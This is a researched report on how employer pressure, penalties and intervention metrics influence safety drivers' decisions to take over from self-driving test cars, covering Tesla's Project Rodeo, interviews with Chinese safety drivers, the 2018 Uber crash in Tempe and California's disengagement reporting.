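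Even obviously dangerous hazards are easier to miss when they are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five online experiments with 16 to 32 drivers each. The drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each contained a hazard that called for an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of clips. Drivers missed the most dangerous quarter of the hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare. In one experiment, telling half the participants about the effect in advance made no difference.

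Feedback after every decision makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was almost a full standard deviation larger in studies with feedback than in studies without it. They suggest that people who are repeatedly told that nothing was there start to expect that nothing will be there. Song and Wolfe used other drivers' ratings to place clips on a danger scale from 0 to 1. The danger level at which participants were as likely as not to call a clip a hazard rose by 0.30 points with feedback and 0.13 points without it. A monitor who is told after each takeover that the car would have coped may also come to expect no danger, even if the engineer means no criticism.

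People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rare. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people who got a warning just as a hazard appeared took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. At 45 mph, a car travels 28 metres in the extra time. The two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

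Practice with known hazards can help people notice rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted extra searches with known targets and told participants afterwards how they had done. Participants then missed fewer rare targets, mainly of the kinds inserted. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned what to look for but had not changed their criterion for reporting a target. Such practice might therefore do little for a driver who sees the hazard but fears the consequences of reacting.

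### Long periods of watching

The operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, but people can also miss hazards when their only task is to watch the road. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful. In a follow-up, detection fell by up to 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

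Psychologists have known about this decline in vigilance since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road*, a review, places most of it in the first 15 minutes of a task. The decline does not appear in every measure. In *Mind the road*, participants pressed a button when a parked car stuck out into their lane, which 12–15% of the parked cars did. Their brain responses during this task did not change significantly over time or differ significantly between automated and manual driving.

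People may detect fewer hazards either because they have become worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes or because they now demand more evidence before responding. False alarms help to distinguish the two, because they should fall along with detections if people are only demanding more evidence.

Researchers have also measured over-trust, which they often call complacency. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommendation to manoeuvre left or right 75% of the time when it was correct and 57% when it was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that most participants failed to correct a face-recognition system when it made a mistake. Accuracy on those trials fell by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure. The difference between pressure levels was not statistically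 significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition.

### Takeover decisions in recent studies

Recent driving studies come closer to the choice a monitor faces, but none isolates the effect of a penalty for taking over. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car, where they could watch videos. The first 15-minute drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily and the car swerved slightly four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. Takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time participants spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

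This is what the threshold model predicts when a mistake becomes both more likely and more costly. But the weather, the swerves and the money changed together, so the rise can't be attributed to the money alone. The payment also penalised bad driving in general, although everyone received full pay in the end. A reprimand for needless takeovers would instead discourage drivers from taking over.

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing such a penalty. Fifteen drivers typed text messages while a simulated car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who had either stepped into the road or was walking safely on the pavement. The researchers had warned the drivers that they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily. On average, the drivers took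 2.7 to 2.8 seconds to touch the controls, which left almost no time to brake. Because every driver got the same warning, the results don't show how much of the delay came from the penalty and how much from looking up from a phone.

Drivers with very little time may not weigh the consequences at all. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate the possible outcomes of takeover decisions, such as avoiding a collision or losing time. The researchers used the ratings to calculate the best choice in each situation, given how often the car's advice was right. In two simulator studies with 54 people each, participants chose by pressing a key. With ample time, their choices scored 15.4% below the best possible result. The gap was 24.4% when they had 2.5 seconds and 48.8% when they had half a second. When rushed, they followed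 the car's advice more often in the collision task and took the cautious option more often when overtaking or choosing a route. If real drivers behave similarly, a reprimand may affect split-second decisions mainly through habits drivers have already formed.

People also wait when nobody penalises them for intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave an exploring robot more time on its own and stepped in only when it was inefficient or failing. One participant of intermediate skill waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. These operators waited because of what they knew about the robot rather than to avoid a penalty. Ordinary drivers on real roads tend to do the opposite. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit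 Human Feedback* (2026), earlier research found that most driver-initiated takeovers were unnecessary for safety and simply adjusted the car's behaviour to the driver's liking.

Participants in the experiments on payoffs, rare targets, vigilance, complacency and takeovers faced no real danger from a mistake. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues did study drivers' vigilance on real roads, but not the effect of penalties.

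No published study appears to have varied the penalty for intervening on a person who was monitoring a real system. In the experiments, people did shift their criterion in the direction the model predicts when payoffs changed. How far a reprimand would shift a safety driver's threshold is unknown, and laboratory results could overstate or understate the effect. The driver of a real car risks injury, which should encourage early takeovers, but may also depend on the job for a living, and no experimenter's penalty can match the threat of losing it.

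## What test drivers are told about taking over

Some test drivers have said that their company wanted them to wait before taking over. They said this in two sets of interviews, one with safety drivers in China and the other with people who tested Tesla's software in the United States.

### Safety drivers in China

Chu and colleagues interviewed each of their 26 drivers for about an hour between March and July 2022. The drivers came from eight companies, and 11 had worked for more than one. The researchers recruited through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and deliberately included women and drivers from different companies, so the sample isn't representative of the industry.

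Sixteen of the drivers had worked for gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. They tended to have low incomes and few other ways to earn a living. One said the pay was modest, but the insurance and housing fund made the job much better than gig driving. Recruits trained for weeks or months, and another driver recalled that about half the group failed the exams. People who struggled to get a job and have few alternatives are likely to take their employer's wishes seriously.

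Companies commonly appraised drivers on their mileage, working hours and accident rate, and the accident rate mattered most. Eight drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. The number of takeovers was not a common criterion. By themselves, these criteria encourage drivers to take over early, because a needless takeover doesn't count against them and a collision does. The pressure to wait came from what companies told drivers about when to take over.

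Companies that cared most about efficient testing and good takeover data were more likely to ask drivers to wait longer before taking over, while those that put safety first were more likely to ask them to take over early. One driver's manager insisted that the driver take over promptly whenever something felt wrong, because waiting risked the company's property and the driver's safety. That driver's team rarely tested the car's limits. Since both kinds of company were testing highly automated cars on public roads, asking drivers to wait looks more like a management choice than a technical necessity.

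The guidance had the most effect when the danger was low. Most drivers said they then tightened or relaxed their criteria for taking over as the company wished, and one described this as part of doing the job well. In emergencies, they said they ignored the guidance and relied on intuition, out of concern for their own safety, their liability and traffic law. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right, and one of them would still do so after being wrong many times. But a takeover in an emergency can come too late, and one driver said some situations develop so fast that nobody could change the outcome.

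Drivers who wait before taking over need to know how the car is likely to behave, and a software update can make that knowledge out of date. Engineers usually gave drivers only a rough idea of what had changed in a new version. One driver nearly hit an obstacle after a remote engineer said that a fault had been fixed. If a company asks for late takeovers just after an update, drivers have to rely on predictions they have had little chance to test.

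### Blame after a crash

The rules about responsibility gave drivers another reason to hesitate. Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible even when the software broke the rules. A company might reimburse a driver for a fine, but it couldn't restore points deducted from their licence. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company's own system for assigning responsibility was unfair.

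Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the software was driving and the driver had not interfered. This protected drivers from blame for the software's mistakes, but it also gave them a reason to keep their hands off the wheel just before a crash. One driver explained that a driver who took over and still crashed might share the blame, while one who did nothing would have failed to do the job. The simple threshold model leaves out the risk of being blamed after a failed intervention because it assumes that interventions always work.

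Several drivers said they would take over anyway, even if they couldn't prevent the crash. One said that fear of liability would never be a reason to allow an accident, but did not know what colleagues would do. Few people would tell an interviewer that they might let a car crash to avoid blame, so these answers are better evidence of what drivers consider acceptable than of what they would do.

The interviews also seem to conflict with the laboratory research on vigilance. Twenty-four drivers said that monitoring the car took much more attention than driving it themselves, and some said they became more alert as a drive went on. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets, which may explain part of the difference. They may also have been reluctant to admit lapses. If their accounts are accurate, inattention explains less of any delay in taking over during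 these trials, and instructions to wait may explain more.

### Project Rodeo

In October 2024, the news site Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a team that tests Tesla's driver-assistance software on public roads. Its reporters interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three engineers, most of whom asked to remain anonymous, according to *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024). The project's smaller groups included a "golden manual" team, which strictly followed the rules and drove without any driver assistance, and a "critical intervention" team, which let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision.

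Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* reports that three members of the critical intervention team and five other drivers who knew its work described this rule. The members were among the project's most experienced drivers and were trained to wait as long as possible before taking over. Drivers and internal documents described cars running red lights, swerving into other lanes and ignoring speed limits while the software was in control. The drivers said they let this happen because supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over. The documents corroborate the cars' behaviour, but the claim about the supervisors rests mainly on what the drivers said.

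Braga reports that when drivers took over because a situation made them uncomfortable, supervisors might also tell them they had acted too soon. Even drivers outside the critical intervention team felt they had to let risky situations continue, or sometimes create them, to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said that nobody had told him to break the law to collect data, but that the company had strongly implied that he should. He was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard.

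If Bernal meant the stop line at a junction, the instruction left very little room for error. A car that reaches the line at 30 mph and then brakes at 0.92 g stops about 10 metres past it, even if the driver reacts instantly. By then it may have driven over a pedestrian crossing and into the path of other traffic.

In the most serious near miss, a car came within about three feet of a cyclist before the test driver hit the brakes. The cyclist jumped off the bike in terror. The driver's trainer called the late reaction "perfect". With the same hard braking, a car can stop within three feet only if it is going about 9 mph or less. The car would have injured the cyclist if it had been going a little faster or the driver had reacted a little later. A driver who is praised for this has good reason to wait as long the next time.

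These accounts are the clearest reported example of deterrence in a field trial. One former driver described running on adrenaline for a whole eight-hour shift, which does not suggest boredom or inattention. The drivers saw the car make mistakes and had time to act, but they held back because of what their supervisors wanted. The main weakness is that most of the sources are anonymous and they may not be typical, since people with complaints are often more willing to talk to a reporter.

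None of the nine reported having been in a crash while testing the software, but this is weak evidence of safety. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay from 2018, estimates that ordinary drivers have one accident reported to the police every 500,000 miles. If each of the nine test drivers covered 40,000 miles, or 360,000 in all, and their method of testing doubled the accident rate, the expected total would be 1.44 accidents. The chance of having none would be e^(−1.44), or about 24%. The mileage is invented, but a group this small could easily avoid a crash even if the practice were much more dangerous than normal driving.

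Tesla gave its customers very different advice. When it released version 9 of its Full Self-Driving test software to some owners in 2021, its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked them to "please be paranoid", as Consumer Reports noted. Employees' extra training can justify giving them different instructions, but people in other cars, on bicycles and on foot face the same danger whoever is behind the wheel.

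### Tesla's test fleet after the investigation

Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston in 2024, is suing the company for firing him after he raised safety concerns. In *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, Richman (2026) reports Medrano's claim that he was responsible for 38 vehicles running around the clock in three shifts. According to the lawsuit, Tesla's own limit is 15 operators per manager. Medrano says he worked up to 80 hours a week and blames understaffing for a collision. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* adds that when he asked for help, human resources told him to put his phone on Do Not Disturb.

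These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, and they concern staffing rather than instructions to delay takeovers. But staffing affects how a company would discover that its drivers were waiting too long, because someone has to review the recordings and talk to the drivers. A manager with more than twice the intended number of operators has little time for either. Drivers under pressure to produce miles could then become more reluctant to take over, without anyone in charge noticing.

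The Houston testing was preparation for a driverless taxi service that Tesla launched there in April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*. In July, the company's AI chief said its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. It also can't show whether late takeovers during testing were safe, or whether they improved the later software.

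### The case for and against waiting

Engineers argue for late takeovers because early ones hide the cause of an error. A former Tesla engineer told Business Insider that the team wanted to know what had led the car to its decision, and that drivers who kept intervening too early prevented this. For example, a car that starts to move out of its lane may have misread the lane markings, detected an obstacle that isn't there or begun a sensible manoeuvre around a real one. In the first half-second, these may look the same to the driver.

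But they may not look the same to an engineer who has the car's log. If the log includes the objects that the software detected and the path it planned, the engineer may be able to find a false obstacle there even if the driver took over at once. The cause of a decision comes before it, so a takeover just afterwards doesn't erase the cause. But the takeover censors what would have happened next, so engineers can't see whether the software would have corrected itself. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger when engineers want to study recoveries than when they want to find the source of a mistake.

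Another former Tesla engineer compared the software to a child who can't learn to ride a bicycle while a parent is always holding it. The comparison makes sense for a system that learns from the consequences of its own actions. But a child who falls off usually bears most of the harm, whereas a test car may hit a stranger. Human takeovers can also help train some systems. In simulator experiments by Huang and colleagues, software that learned from takeovers did worse when the person intervened less often.

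The essay on safety drivers makes a more careful case for accepting some risk, using the example of a driving instructor. Society lets learner drivers put other people in danger because they can't become good drivers in a car park, and the instructor reduces that danger, often with a second brake pedal. A lesson learned by one test car can also improve the whole fleet, while a teenager's practice improves only one driver. But the essay also notes that companies with billions to spend can afford safer methods where they exist.

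The essay proposes that road testing is acceptable if the car and its monitor together are about as safe as an ordinary driver. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles. If ordinary drivers have one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles, the monitor can fail to prevent an accident in at most one of every 500 rescues. If telling the monitor to wait raises the failure rate to one in 100, there will be an accident every 100,000 miles, five times the ordinary rate. The software is the same in both cases, so a company can't justify late takeovers by pointing to the safety record of monitors who were free to act early.

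Test drivers may have less time to wait safely before taking over as the software improves. The essay suggests that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to lull the person monitoring it but not good enough to drive alone. Companies may be most tempted to ask drivers to wait at this stage, when most odd behaviour turns out to be harmless and each remaining fault is harder to find.

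Experts who spoke to Business Insider accepted that late takeovers might speed up development, but said the practice puts test drivers and the public at risk. Whether the lives eventually saved by safer software would outweigh that risk depends on how much sooner late takeovers would produce it, which is very difficult to estimate, and on whether engineers could get the same information another way. Even if late takeovers would save lives overall, they endanger people who, unlike test drivers, have not accepted a job that involves some risk. The cyclist in the near miss would not have known that the car was part of a test.

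Monitors can also, arguably, be too helpful. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites the researcher Jack Stilgoe's observation that people's workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. Some of the Chinese drivers took over to cover up the car's deficiencies, because its mistakes embarrassed them in front of other road users. But a takeover conceals a flaw only if nobody records or examines the reason for it. Better records would solve that problem without requiring drivers to let the mistake continue.

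### Waymo and Cruise

Other companies have looked for the same information off public roads. According to Electrek, Waymo reportedly has a team that does similar work to Tesla's critical intervention team, but in closed environments with dummies. Waymo (2022) described one such test, in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd into the car's path. Staff stage the scene at a 113-acre test site and record it to reproduce in simulation. Engineers can then see how the software responds to a sudden hazard without waiting for one to occur on a city street.

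On public roads, Waymo's stated policy gave drivers more freedom. In an account of its San Francisco testing, Waymo (2022) said that trained specialists could take over "when they felt appropriate". The company had first tested the system in simulation and on a closed course, and its cars then drove more than 2.7 million miles autonomously in the city in 2021. A large trial can therefore operate under a rule that leaves the decision to the driver, though Waymo's account doesn't show how the rule worked in practice.

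The evidence about Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, is thinner. Braga reports that Cruise and Waymo pointed to rigorous testing in controlled environments or described their systems as "fundamentally different" from Tesla's. In those responses, neither company said what supervisors told drivers about when to take over. The clearest contrast with Tesla is therefore where Waymo stages its most dangerous tests. It is less certain that the companies differed in how they treated drivers who intervened early.

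Drivers also take over late when no employer asks them to. Mukherjee and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. They attribute these users' delayed interventions partly to difficulty understanding what the software was doing. A company that found late takeovers among its test drivers would need to rule out this explanation before blaming its instructions.

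None of these accounts directly compares the two kinds of instruction by measuring crashes and near misses per mile with the same software on similar roads. Comparing companies is not enough, because their cars differ too. One of the Chinese drivers who had worked for two companies recalled that the first company's car often braked abruptly and caused conflicts with other road users, while the second's was much smoother. If the second company also had fewer crashes, the reason could be its better software rather than its instructions about taking over.

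## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator responsible for monitoring the car, was streaming a television show on her phone. Unlike Tesla's test drivers, who described seeing their cars make mistakes and holding back, Vasquez had stopped looking at the road. The trial's incentives may still have contributed, because Uber had made several decisions that left safety largely dependent on one person's alertness.

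The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame, had the car's data and video of the road and of Vasquez. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away.

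| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
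| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, which switched off the automated driving |

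Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted her path from how objects of the newly assigned type usually move, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

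### Why the car didn't brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert. If the software could then still avoid the collision within its limits, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

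Uber said it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It accepted more missed interventions by the software in exchange for fewer needless ones, a tradeoff that human monitors also face. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the missed interventions, but the operator had no way of knowing that the software had detected a hazard and was waiting.

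The recorded speeds show how much the pause mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of about 0.85 g. The road surface allowed 0.92 g, so full braking, applied instantly, would have stopped the car less than two metres from her, but the software could not brake that hard.

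Removing the pause alone would therefore not have prevented the crash. If the software had braked immediately but within its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, mainly because the braking would have built up so slowly. If the braking had also built up as fast as Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the late recognition of the hazard and the gentle braking limits mattered at least as much as the pause.

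The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

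### What Uber expected of its operators

With the Volvo system off and the software's braking restricted, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The sources differ on when Uber expected operators to take over. A footnote in the accident report says they were to intervene only if a collision was imminent, and not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. But the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that operators had to be ready to take control "for any reason", including when the car ran a red light, entered another lane or left its route. The car's tablet also had separate buttons for recording takeovers in hazardous and non-hazardous situations, so Uber evidently expected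 some takeovers before a collision was imminent.

The footnote may refer only to emergencies that the software had detected. Even so, waiting until a collision was certain would have been dangerous. An operator who recognised the emergency at the same moment as the software, and took half a second to brake fully, would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph.

Until late 2017, each test car had two operators. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. The company said this allowed it to run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles two drivers could log.

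The change also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A software engineer told Business Insider that this was like looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

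Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have found out what its operators were doing. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine. Vasquez was therefore not the only operator who used a phone, but the reviews can't establish how common this was because most of them followed a report.

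A shortage of supervisors doesn't obviously explain the lack of checks. Uber's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, close to the limit of 15 operators per manager that Tesla reportedly set for its own test fleet. Reviewing even a small sample of Vasquez's driving might have revealed her inattention. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg a lap later. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

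The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that an Uber manager named Miller emailed the company five days before the crash to urge a review of the programme and warn that safety drivers needed better training.

### Inattention or deterrence

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency did not list pressure to avoid interventions as a cause.

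The video and the car's data support that omission. Vasquez didn't look back at the road until about a second before impact. She began to steer roughly a second later, a plausible reaction time that shows no sign of reluctance. She had also taken control about 19 minutes earlier, three seconds after an alert that the automated driving was about to switch off. But the car had prompted her, so this doesn't show how willing she was to take over on her own judgement.

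Uber's formal rewards also did not clearly discourage takeovers. The company paid Vasquez by the hour and based operators' bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not mileage. Vasquez received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 and had never been reprimanded. Supervisors could have considered how often an operator took over when applying such broad criteria, but there is no evidence that they did. Vasquez's bonus shows that an operator could be rewarded for good performance without anyone checking whether they watched the road.

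Operators could be fired for using their phones, but that rule didn't prevent Vasquez's lapse. Operators had little reason to fear being caught, and Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, consistent with laboratory research on how people's vigilance declines.

### Targets and a ride for the chief executive

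Press reports show that Uber counted interventions and wanted fewer of them. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes internal figures from 2017, when the cars needed an intervention about once a mile. Uber also tracked how far its cars drove between interventions to prevent harm and between "bad experiences", such as harsh braking. A takeover therefore worsened one of Uber's scores, and a sudden stop could worsen another.

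Shortly after the crash, the New York Times reported on Uber's performance in Arizona, using internal documents and people familiar with the operation. Boing Boing (2018) says the report found that the cars needed an intervention every 13 miles on average. But Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* and Autofile (2018) say it found that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention, which would mean the cars performed worse than that. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California, but the two companies may have counted different kinds of takeover.

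These figures also make it less clear that reliable automation made operators and managers complacent. In a statement attached to the accident report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. Yet a car that needs an intervention at least every 13 miles would need about one on each lap of the Tempe route. However, many of these interventions may have been for minor problems, and the software may have performed better on a route it had driven so often. If so, an operator could still have come to trust it in ordinary traffic.

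The Arizona team also wanted to take Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride without human intervention, according to the New York Times report, as quoted by Boing Boing. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving unit and was due to visit Phoenix in April 2018, but he cancelled the visit after the crash. Fortune (2018) adds that Uber had planned to start a self-driving car service in Arizona by December.

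Drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, Business Insider reported that a November 2017 product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

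The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave a different reason. They argued in their email that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users if the operator didn't take over in time. This resembles the concern about false alarms that Uber later described to NTSB. Both motives could have played a part. But the document can't explain why Uber removed the second operator, because Uber had begun that change before November.

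Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones, and one former engineer blamed the bonuses for "everything that drives bad behaviors". Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had been eligible and that it had ended the scheme. There is no sign that operators were eligible. The operators' reported complaints were about long hours, poor communication and working alone, not about having to delay takeovers.

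The reports make it plausible that Uber's targets discouraged some operators from intervening, but not that they made Vasquez look at a phone. There is stronger evidence that the demand for data affected the company's own choices. Using one operator per car let Uber drive more test miles with the same workforce, and Uber acknowledged that it wanted to run more cars. The demand for data therefore helped weaken oversight, though it has not been shown to have made Vasquez less willing to intervene.

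### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and ordered internal and external safety reviews. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, including one whose only job was to watch the road and take over if needed. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if that person looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

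Uber removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on how the car should choose between the two systems' commands. Uber therefore needed no more than about nine months to overcome the obstacles that had led it to switch off a working safety system. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it was then testing at much lower speeds than in Tempe.

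In a simulation that Uber ran with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This was Uber's own test of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

Other reforms addressed incentives. The internal review recommended changing how operators' performance was measured so that it rewarded safety and attentiveness. Uber moved operational safety and training into a new safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. Unlike a second operator or a camera, these changes could help someone who sees a problem but fears the consequences of interrupting a test. The NTSB did not report whether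 operators took over earlier as a result.

Uber also reconsidered how it measured progress. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) describes a safety self-assessment in which the company discussed performance measurement. According to Business Insider, Uber admitted that some of its earlier measures created "perverse incentives". *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, whose author had advised the self-driving unit, also takes Uber to accept that disengagement counts alone can reward the wrong behaviour. Uber's reported admission doesn't establish that these measures contributed to the crash.

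Uber's leaders described the company's responsibility differently. At a staff meeting in November 2018, Khosrowshahi admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. WardsAuto's *Uber Improves ‘Safety Culture’ in Aftermath of Fatal AV Accident* reports that in 2019 the self-driving unit's head of safety, Nat Beuse, disputed the perception that Uber had been doing something "way crazy". Uber had expected to need until 2024 to put its full safety management system in place, but it agreed to sell the unit in December 2020.

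### The criminal case

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case shows that a monitor can face prosecution for failing to intervene even when investigators find that the company's decisions contributed to the harm. The threat of prosecution can give monitors a reason to keep watching only if they think a lapse is likely to end in a crash, and Vasquez may not have thought so after 73 uneventful laps.

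## Publishing intervention counts as a measure of progress

Uber's intervention figures for Arizona became public only because reporters obtained internal documents. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year, and it published the reports. Publication gives a company a reason to want fewer takeovers, even when a takeover would not deprive its engineers of useful data. California ended the requirement in April 2026, after concluding that the counts were of little use for judging safety.

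### What California required

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required each company to report its disengagements once a year. A disengagement counted if the automated driving was deactivated after a detected failure of the technology or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For each one, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also listed the autonomous miles each car had driven each month, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement.

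The reporting requirement applied only to testing. A company with a permit to deploy its cars commercially did not have to report disengagements for them, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

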